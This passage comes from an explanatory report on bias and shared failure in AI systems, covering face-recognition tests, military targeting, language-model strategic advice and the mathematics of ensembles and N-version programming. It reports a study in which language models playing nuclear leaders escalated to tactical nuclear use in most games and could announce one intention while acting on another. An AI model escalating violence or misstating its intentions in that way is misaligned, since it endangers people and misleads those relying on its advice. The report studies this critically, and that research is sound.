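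NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running results page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes these shifts partly to training sets with too few faces from some groups. The agency's slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), add that developers do not train the programs to equalise false-match rates. Misses, by contrast, often come from poor photographs, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for a tall person. Better cameras therefore reduce misses, but false matches differ between groups even when every picture is good.

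Small rates matter because a search compares one photograph with a whole database. If the false-match rate for a single pair is m and the database holds N people, the chance that a search for someone who is not in it produces at least one false match is

1 − (1 − m)ᴺ, which is roughly N × m when that product is small.

The slides give the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and none between the sexes. A thousand searches for women who aren't in it produce about 200 false alarms, compared with 8 for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the database. The operator can't give each group its own threshold, because the system usually can't adjust to the person in the photograph. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false matches.

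### What NIST found

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the largest early study, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

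Two of the patterns affect how useful a second model would be. Some algorithms developed in China had low false-match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual result. Running one of these beside a typical Western algorithm would have exposed the problem by producing many disagreements over East Asian faces. But false matches were more common among women than men across algorithms and datasets, so two algorithms with this bias could both falsely match the same two women, and the operator would have no warning.

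Accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, but the differences remain in many products. The 2025 slides compare algorithms on a search of border photographs. With one algorithm, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Some of that gap arose because the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. After dividing by 3.4, the false-match rate per comparison is still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the false alarms of Eastern European women.

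Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, showed that a product's advertised false-match rate can be far from its rate for a particular group. One algorithm from 2023 had an overall rate of 3 in 100,000. At the same threshold, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Grother advises buyers to avoid algorithms with large differences between groups and to measure false matches in their own operations. The 2019 study found some very accurate search programs with no detectable difference in false matches between groups. Choosing one of those may help a buyer more than adding a second program with the same bias.

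### The British police test

British police search a national database of custody photographs with a program called Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan. The National Physical Laboratory tested the version that police were using (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

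With no threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, an overall score of 99.9 per cent that would satisfy most buyers. The differences appeared when the testers applied a threshold and looked at searches for people who were not in the database. A hit in the table means the right person was one of the top two candidates and scored above the threshold.

| Group | Hits at 0.9 | Hits at 0.8 | False alarms at 0.8 | False alarms at 0.7 |
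|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database produced a false alarm about one time in ten. The rate for White subjects was so low that it seems to rest on about one false alarm. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false alarms but created a different inequality, because the program missed 17 per cent of the Black men and 2 per cent of the Asian subjects who were in the database.

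The results for Asian subjects look like a simple shift in scores, with more hits and more false alarms than for White subjects. A separate threshold could correct that if the police knew which group they were searching for. Black subjects had more false alarms at a threshold of 0.8 and fewer hits at 0.9, so the program was worse at telling Black subjects apart, and no threshold can fully correct that.

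Each group's share of the false alarms also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated the false alarms at 0.7 as if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests. White men would then account for 69 per cent of searches but 29 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates, and Asian men for 7 per cent of searches but 27 per cent of those candidates. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and well posed, unlike many crime-scene pictures. The laboratory tested only the program's output, whereas in practice more than one officer usually reviews the candidates.

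### Bias in targeting

No public test of a military system comes close to this. SIPRI followed its 2024 paper with a legal study, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which Bruun and Bo summarise. The study draws on interviews and a workshop with experts, so it identifies ways harm could happen but gives no error rates.

Bruun and Bo describe two main dangers. A system may mark civilians as threats, especially when the enemy wears no uniform and the system has to rely on behaviour. It may also fail to detect civilians, so that an officer approves a strike believing nobody is nearby. The second error is harder to catch in a decision-support system because there is no label for a person to check. Bruun and Bo argue that the laws of war may already require armed forces to reduce such bias, since attackers must take constant care to spare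 civilians.

They recommend training data that represents the place where the system will be used, and several layers of human checking. They also acknowledge that getting better data requires an army to collect more information about local people, which may extend surveillance over them. They would limit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves to cases that do not depend on judging people, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects far from civilians.

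### Leanings in strategic advice

Bias is harder to define for a language model that advises on strategy, because nobody can mark a recommendation to blockade a port right or wrong as they can a face match. Researchers can instead measure whether the model leans toward one kind of action, recommending it more often than other models do, or more often for one country than for another in similar circumstances.

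The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Washington think tank CSIS published in 2025, measures leanings of both kinds. They wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and had each model choose from set responses for different countries. The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama recommended significantly more escalation than Claude and GPT-4o. All seven showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

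An adviser who consulted both Qwen2 and Claude would have noticed that they differed on escalation. Their bias by country would have been much harder to spot, because all the models often shared it. It may come from the training text such models share, which documents American and British interventions heavily, but the benchmark didn't test what caused the models' choices. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the specific rankings are out of date.

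Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a longer test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model chose from a ladder of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it could announce one intention and act on another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

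The models also had tendencies of their own. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost them, but it escalated sharply when there was a deadline and won three-quarters of those games. A second model could reveal this tendency by recommending something different as the deadline approached, but it would not reveal the refusal to give way, because all three models shared it.

The games are weaker evidence about real advice than the 95 per cent figure suggests. Only models played, so the games do not show that people would have behaved better under the same rules. The rules could also have caused the shared behaviour, perhaps by making concessions look like defeat. To find out, researchers would need to have people play the same game, or change what counts as winning and see whether the models still refuse to concede.

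### What a second model can expose

Suppose models 1 and 2 each recommend a level of force from 0 to 100. Let t be the level a well-informed panel would choose, s the bias both models share, p₁ and p₂ the biases specific to each, and e₁ and e₂ random noise.

model 1 = t + s + p₁ + e₁

model 2 = t + s + p₂ + e₂

difference = (p₁ − p₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The shared lean s cancels when one model's recommendation is subtracted from the other's. If the panel would choose 40, the shared lean is 25, the peculiar leans are −5 and +5, and there is no noise, the models recommend 60 and 70. An officer sees a gap of 10 and may take the average, 65. Averaging cancels the peculiar leans here, but the result is still 25 too high. The gap also doesn't show that the lower recommendation is closer to the panel's answer.

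Adding a third or tenth model with the same lean would not help either. Exposing that lean requires something outside the group of models, such as the known identities in a face test or the judgement of people who did not see the models' answers. Leans peculiar to one model are still worth catching, and buyers rarely know beforehand which kind a model has. But agreement between models is evidence only against a lean peculiar to one of them, and an officer who takes it as evidence that the advice is unbiased will be overconfident.

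### People are biased too

Defenders of these systems reply that the alternative is people, who are also biased. For faces, the evidence largely supports the defenders. Grother reports that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at a demographic group that is new to them. People may still do better with faces they know well, with twins, and when a small feature rules out a match. Grother and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy varies with their own demographic group and that of the person in the photograph. Replacing a biased algorithm with unaided officers could therefore make matters worse.

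A program compares less favourably with human officers when many of them use the same one. Twenty officers have partly different biases, so one may catch another's mistake. Police forces across the UK used the same face-search program, so its bias was present in all their searches. A person misjudged by a shared system can face the same error everywhere it is used.

A better reply is that developers can correct a model's bias once they have measured it, which is hard to do with a person. The British case partly supports this. The program dated from 2020, and the supplier had updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident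 Database. It also commissioned a test of a different supplier's algorithm for a new national service, described in its *Summary* (2025). One well-chosen model, tested group by group, might therefore solve the problem without a second model.

But measuring the bias did not promptly lead to its correction. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had known of the bias for over a year and successfully argued against a measure to reduce it, because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes every false alarm but lowers overall hits from 99.0 to 91.9 per cent, which is why a stricter setting is unpopular. The police lose those hits, while false alarms harm other people, who may never learn that the program picked them out. Outside supervision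 did not force a correction either. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that nobody had previously told the office, the UK's data regulator, about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Armed forces would find the measurement much harder. The laboratory could count false alarms because it knew the identity of all 401 volunteers. After a strike on a suspected militant, an army may never find out who the person was. If it records the dead as militants because the system labelled them that way, its records will show a low error rate. Developers who train the next model on those records will pass the bias on to it.

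## What it means for models to fail independently

If model A is wrong on a share a of cases and model B on a share b, their errors are independent, in the sense defined earlier, when

P(both wrong) = a × b

Suppose two vehicle models, A and B, each mislabel 10 per cent of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle 1 per cent of the time. If both do so 5 per cent of the time, B mislabels half of the vehicles that A mislabels, five times its overall rate, so it is a much weaker check on A. If they never mislabel the same vehicle, B is always right when A is wrong. This is better than independence, which is a reference point rather than the best possible result.

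### Different teams, different code, different answers

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes three things that people often confuse: differences in how programs are built, differences between the programs themselves, and differences in when they fail. Only differences in when programs fail help a user directly. The other two make such differences more likely but do not guarantee them.

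Two companies could train vehicle models separately, but if both bought the same collection of images, both models might learn that bare earth means "military". Two models that share no code could also both fail on half-hidden vehicles, because the visible part gives little information. Models that share code can still fail differently. For example, the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained often disagreed, although they shared code and data.

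Disagreement is also a poor measure of independence. When there are only two possible labels, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Two independent models that each err 10 per cent of the time will disagree on 18 per cent of vehicles. Two that each err 40 per cent of the time will disagree on 48 per cent, simply because they are less accurate. With more than two labels, the models can disagree and both be wrong, as when one labels a lorry "tank" and the other "howitzer". To find out whether errors are independent, a buyer needs to know the correct answers.

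### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking several judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, by majority vote. If the voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the chance that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

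Take three vehicle models that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The majority is wrong if all three are wrong or if exactly two are:

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.001 + 0.027 = 2.8 per cent

With five models the figure is 0.86 per cent, and with nine it is 0.09 per cent. Each model must also be right more than half the time, which matters as much as independence. If each were wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three would be wrong 65 per cent of the time, and adding more models would raise that rate.

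The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who do not influence one another may still not be independent, because their votes usually have common causes. Jurors who vote in secret have all heard the same witness, and if the witness lied convincingly, many of them will be wrong together. Similarly, vehicle models that never exchange data may receive the same photograph of a snowy field.

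One possible repair is to consider separately the cases that share a common cause. Among trials with a lying witness, the jurors' remaining errors might well be independent. But the theorem also requires jurors to be usually right in those trials, and they probably aren't. Enlarging the jury would make its verdict more reliable after honest testimony but more likely to be wrong after the lie. Independence and competence therefore rarely both hold for the same set of cases.

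### Cases that are hard for every model

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed this approach when some inputs are harder than others. They defined θ(x) as the share of programs that fail on input x, out of all those that teams might write for a task. For learned models, θ(x) can be the share of models that fail on x, out of all those a training procedure might produce.

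Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both wrong) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only when every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, even programs from teams that had no contact will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

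Suppose 90 per cent of vehicles are easy, and any model mislabels them 2 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because snow covers them, and any model mislabels them 82 per cent of the time. Each model's overall error rate is still 10 per cent.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 2% | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| Two models both wrong | 0.04% | 67.2% | 6.8% | 1% |
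| Three models all wrong | 0.001% | 55.1% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Majority of three wrong | 0.1% | 91.4% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

The formula gives the same result for two models. The average of θ is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.1)² + 0.1 × (0.82 − 0.1)² = 0.0576. The square and the variance add up to 0.0676, or 6.8 per cent. When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about two-thirds of the time.

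The majority vote eliminates almost all errors on easy vehicles, but there were few such errors before. It increases errors on hard vehicles, because most models are wrong about each one. Adding models strengthens both effects. A majority of five is wrong 9.6 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 9.9 per cent. The error rate approaches 10 per cent as the group grows, because a very large group gets every hard vehicle wrong. Three models are therefore the best number here, but they are only slightly better than one.

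The independence assumption can mislead even when the cases are less hard than these. In an example by Eckhardt and Lee, every possible program is right on about 99 per cent of inputs, and at most a tenth of the possible programs fail on any one of the rest. A single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs cuts failures roughly a hundredfold, but independence would predict a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, while an engineer who assumed independence would think five were enough. Eckhardt and Lee chose these input difficulties because they seemed plausible, and said that measurements were lacking.

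They also found that a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single program if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. This condition is not necessary, because the vehicle example violates it and three models still do slightly better than one.

These results are averages over all the groups a buyer might get. A particular pair of programs might never fail together, and in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. Buyers can use the averages when deciding whether to order several models, but they still have to test the models they get.

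### Methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same pool of possible programs, so what is hard for one is equally hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, relaxed that assumption. A manager can make teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, and each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. If θA(x) is the share of method A's programs that fail on x, and θB(x) the share of method B's, then

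P(both wrong) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The first term is again the result under independence. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two methods can in theory do better than they would if they failed independently.

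We can see how much the overlap matters by keeping the earlier figures but giving each method its own 10 per cent of hard vehicles. Method A might do poorly on vehicles in snow, for example, and method B on vehicles under trees.

| Share of vehicles hard for both methods | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same hard cases) | 6.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 1% (overlap by chance) | 1.0% |
| 0% (no overlap) | 0.36% |

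Each row of this table shows two models, and all eight models have an overall error rate of 10 per cent. Halving the overlap nearly halves the joint failures, even though the models are still far from independent. A buyer could therefore gain a lot from models that differ only moderately.

Doing better than independence may be rare in practice. Littlewood and Miller compared methods using data from two earlier experiments, according to Littlewood and colleagues. The correlation between the methods' difficulties was positive in one experiment and negative in the other, but the negative case was contrived. Measuring these difficulties, θA and θB, requires many programs from each method, which no ordinary software project can afford. It is easier for small learned models because developers can retrain them dozens of times with different random seeds, but this is impractical for the largest models.

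The formula also assumes that the system fails only when both models do, as with a reactor that either of two safety systems can shut down. When models decide by majority vote, using different methods can make the system wrong more often. Suppose snow, fog and dusk each affect a separate 5 per cent of images. Method A's models fail on all images with snow or fog, method B's on those with fog or dusk, and method C's on those with dusk or snow, and none fails on any other image. Every model is then wrong on 10 per cent of images. Three models from method A fail on the same images, so their majority is also wrong 10 per cent of the time. With one model from each method, two of the three fail in each condition, and the majority is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods when two out of three models decide.

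Accuracy matters as well as difference. A model from an unusual method may fail on different cases but fail so often that two ordinary models would do better. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that if models' errors are independent and each model is right more than half the time, the best group of a given size is simply the most accurate models. The proof assumes that questions have two equally common answers and that the models' votes are combined in the best possible way. Under those assumptions, the only reason to prefer a less accurate model is that the more accurate ones fail together.

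### Averaging numerical estimates

Some models give a number instead of a label, like the model described earlier that counts people in a building. An officer can average several counts. For an average of k estimates, Ueda and Nakano showed in 1996 that

expected squared error = bias² + variance/k + (1 − 1/k) × covariance

*DICE* (2021) defines these terms. Bias and variance have the same statistical meanings as before, averaged over the models. Covariance measures how much two models deviate from their own typical estimates in the same direction at the same time.

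Suppose several models each have the counting model's bias of −2 people and a variance of 9, and the covariance between any two is 3.

| Models averaged | Bias² | Variance/k | Covariance term | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Very many | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Averaging does not remove the models' shared bias or the scatter they have in common. If the covariance were zero, averaging nine models would reduce the error to 5, most of it bias.

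A related result applies to a single case, with no retraining. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, quote it from work by Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their average

Suppose three models count 7, 8 and 12 people in a building with 10 people inside. Their average is 9, which has a squared error of 1. The models' own squared errors are 9, 4 and 4, which average 5.7, and their squared distances from 9 are 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.7. The difference is 1, as the formula predicts. Since the average squared distance cannot be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the models' mean squared error, although it may well be larger than that of the best model.

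Making models disagree more can make their average worse. Replacing the 12 with a wild guess of 30, for example, would increase the disagreement, but it would add more to the first term than to the second. Wood, Mu and colleagues argue that developers should balance disagreement against bias and variance rather than maximise it.

The formula also does not apply to votes, where disagreement can help or hurt depending on which answer is correct. If two models label a lorry "civilian" and a third labels it "military", the vote corrects the third model's mistake if the lorry is civilian, but discards the only correct answer if it is military. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases.

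### The effective number of votes

The error decomposition leads to a convenient summary of how much a group of correlated models is worth. Error correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. For two models that are each wrong on a share p of cases,

r = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation between the two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models are always wrong on the same cases. For the models with shared hard cases, it is (0.0676 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.64.

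If k models have equal variance and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is the variance of one model multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With independent models the multiplier would be 1 divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models whose average would scatter just as much:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged how the meanings of two sentences were related, and the average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five models with the same correlation would provide 1.95. As the number of models grows, the result approaches 1/r, so no number of such models could provide more than about 2.6 effective votes.

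The effective number of votes measures how much an average varies, and it can mislead anyone who uses it to predict the result of a vote. In the example of snow, fog and dusk, any two of the three models have a correlation of 0.44, which gives 1.6 effective votes, but their majority is wrong more often than any one of them.

It is also a poor guide to how often all the models fail together. Kohli's models were each wrong on about 32 per cent of items. If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on about 11 per cent of items, and all nine would be wrong on fewer than one in 10,000. All nine were actually wrong on 5.1 per cent.

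Votes among correlated models can level off well above zero error, just as averages do. Turkmen and colleagues calculated the limit for a model of errors in which each language model has a hidden score on every question and is wrong when the score is too low. Part of the score is common to all the language models, and the rest is separate random noise. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them, combined in the best possible way, would be wrong on about 3.5 per cent of questions. (The correlation between hidden scores is not the same as r, which applies to the errors themselves.)

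### When every model is wrong

Many ways of combining models end by choosing an answer that at least one of them gave. A majority vote does this, as does a program that decides which model to trust on each case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no such rule can be right when every model is wrong, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate

The all-wrong rate is the share of cases on which every model in the group is wrong. A rule that chooses among the models' answers can improve on the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. In the example with shared hard cases, one model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and all three are wrong together 5.5 per cent of the time, so a perfect choice would remove 4.5 percentage points of error, while the majority vote removes only 0.7.

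With nine of these models, the all-wrong rate falls to 1.7 per cent. At least one model is now right about almost every vehicle, but the majority is wrong 9.9 per cent of the time because the few models that are right about a hard vehicle are outvoted. Extra models could still help, but only with a rule that identifies when the minority is right.

A group can avoid the limit by referring a case to a person or by producing an answer that no member gave, but something has to prompt it to do so. When there are only two labels, models that are all wrong also all agree, so an officer who investigates only disagreements will never look at these cases. With more labels, the models may give different wrong answers, and their disagreement can still alert the officer.

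### Why testing pairs is not enough

Chen shows that a buyer generally can't work out the all-wrong rate for three or more models from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair is uncorrelated, so any two are both wrong 25 per cent of the time. The table gives three ways this can happen. Each pattern has one letter per model, W for wrong or R for right, and the patterns in each row are equally likely.

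| Possible patterns | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WWR, WRW, RWW, RRR | 0% | 75% |
| All eight combinations of W and R | 12.5% | 50% |
| WWW, WRR, RWR, RRW | 25% | 25% |

In the first row, each model is wrong in two of the four patterns, and each pair is wrong together in one. The same is true in the third row, where all the pairs are wrong together in the same pattern, WWW. In the second row, the models are fully independent, like three fair coin tosses. A buyer who tested the models only singly and in pairs would get identical results for all three groups.

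The group that is most often entirely wrong also has the most accurate majority. For any three models,

majority wrong = sum of the three rates at which pairs are both wrong − 2 × all-wrong rate

The subtraction is needed because a case that all three models get wrong is counted three times, once for each pair. The majority is wrong less often when the pairs' joint errors fall on the same cases than when they fall on different ones. This difference can also arise at less extreme error rates. If three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are uncorrelated in pairs, all three can be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent of cases. As that rate rises from 0 to 1 per cent, the majority's error rate falls from 3 to 1 per cent.

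With larger groups the differences can be much greater. Chen considers models with a common-cause failure, meaning that one shared reason makes all of them fail at once. It strikes on a share s of cases, and on the rest the models err independently at a rate e. The all-wrong rate for k models is then

s + (1 − s) × eᵏ

Suppose a corrupted image feed makes every vehicle model fail on 5 per cent of images, and each model independently mislabels 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each model is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.47. A second group of models could have the same error rate and correlation without a common fault if the difficulty of images varied smoothly, with the probability of error following a beta distribution with parameters 1/9 and 1. Nine models from the first group would all be wrong on 5.0 per cent of images, compared with 1.2 per cent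 for nine from the second. Adding more models could bring the second figure arbitrarily close to zero, but the first would never fall below 5 per cent.

Buyers therefore have to run the whole group on cases with known answers and count the cases that every model gets wrong. Such cases are usually rare, so the estimated rate will be rough unless the test is large. In one of Chen's tests, all the models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

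The test also has to include hard cases as often as they occur in use. In the example with shared hard cases, all three models are wrong on 5.5 per cent of vehicles when 10 per cent of the vehicles are hard. If only 2 per cent of the test images showed hard vehicles, the measured rate would be about 1.1 per cent, and the air force would expect only a fifth of the joint failures that would occur in use.

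## Ways of making systems fail differently

A spare part protects a machine against wear because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but a spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original and so does not protect against them. Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, as computers began to control railways, reactors and aircraft. They responded with design diversity, which means deliberately building redundant components in different ways so that they do not share faults.

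For software, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming, the majority-vote method that Eckhardt and Lee later analysed. N teams each write a program from the same specification of what it must do. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, adds rules to isolate the teams from each other and make their programs as different as possible.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

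In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for the same task. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from that of a carefully checked reference program.

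The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed. Programs written far apart also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Californian program failed on all of them, although independence would predict less than one shared failure for that pair.

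Some joint failures came from the same gap in knowledge. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. But Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that unrelated mistakes can also cause failures on the same inputs. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of ten conditions holds. A program that wrongly reports one condition as true gives a false alarm only when none of the ten holds, since otherwise the alarm should sound anyway. If none holds on 10 per cent of inputs, two programs that make this mistake about different conditions can fail only on those inputs. Joint failures are then ten times as common as independence predicts. The interceptor task has many steps of this kind, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case.

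In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and testing code. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. The table gives results per million inputs. A joint failure is an input on which at least two programs failed.

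| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting reduced the students' failures about 18-fold. This is a large gain, but if the failures had been independent, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

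Voting among the agents' programs cut the average number of failures only threefold, from 387 to 131, and much of that drop came from a single bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and discarding it would have cut the average to 173 without any voting. About two-thirds of the groups of three never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures and never had more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them had the same fault. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting removed most of the faults found in only one program but not the one that many programs shared.

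### The dispute, and the case for one good program

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the 1986 result. They said that the student programmers had worked casually on a small problem, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment. They also said that the UCLA researchers had never tested statistically for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent.

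The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence, but their critics had a better case on the value of careful development. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that used the stricter process with more extensive testing. After the first round of acceptance tests, 7 of its 12 programs had no known faults, and an average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single program. The reduction in the NASA experiment was only fourfold.

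One of the critics, Mark Joseph, also objected to the definition of failure. If three programs give three different wrong answers, a voting system can detect the problem and give no answer, which Joseph did not count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that, by that definition, a program that never answered would be perfectly reliable. Which definition makes sense depends on the task, because a railway signal can turn red while someone investigates, but an interceptor that never launches has failed.

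A more practical objection is that the money for three programs could go into one. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes a 2001 article in which the computer scientist Lui Sha compared the two options for a fixed budget and nearly always preferred one reliable program. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, preferred several versions, especially where the consequences of failure are severe. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, claimed only that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable on average than a single version. Such experiments don't settle how to spend a fixed budget, because the single program doesn't receive the money for the other two.

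Bishop gives a simple calculation that shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that a program has no faults, and count a group of three as safe only if at least two of its programs have none. If faults arise separately in each program, the earlier majority-vote calculation gives the chance of a safe group as

p² × (3 − 2p)

If each program has a 50 per cent chance of having no faults, the group is no better than one program. At 90 per cent, the group is safe 97 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent its risk is about a thirtieth of a single program's. Diversity therefore helps most when each program is already good. But if tripling the budget would raise a single program's chance of having no faults from 90 to 98 per cent, the single program would be the better choice. The decision therefore depends on how much the extra money would improve a single program, and Knight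 and Leveson noted that only one of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with such alternatives.

Several versions can also help developers find faults before delivery. In a repeat of one reactor-protection experiment, comparing the programs' outputs exposed 31 of 33 known faults. Developers of vehicle models could do something similar by labelling the images on which two models disagree and adding them to the training data. They would then need the second model only during development. This method would miss images that both models get wrong in the same way.

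### Aircraft, reactors and common causes

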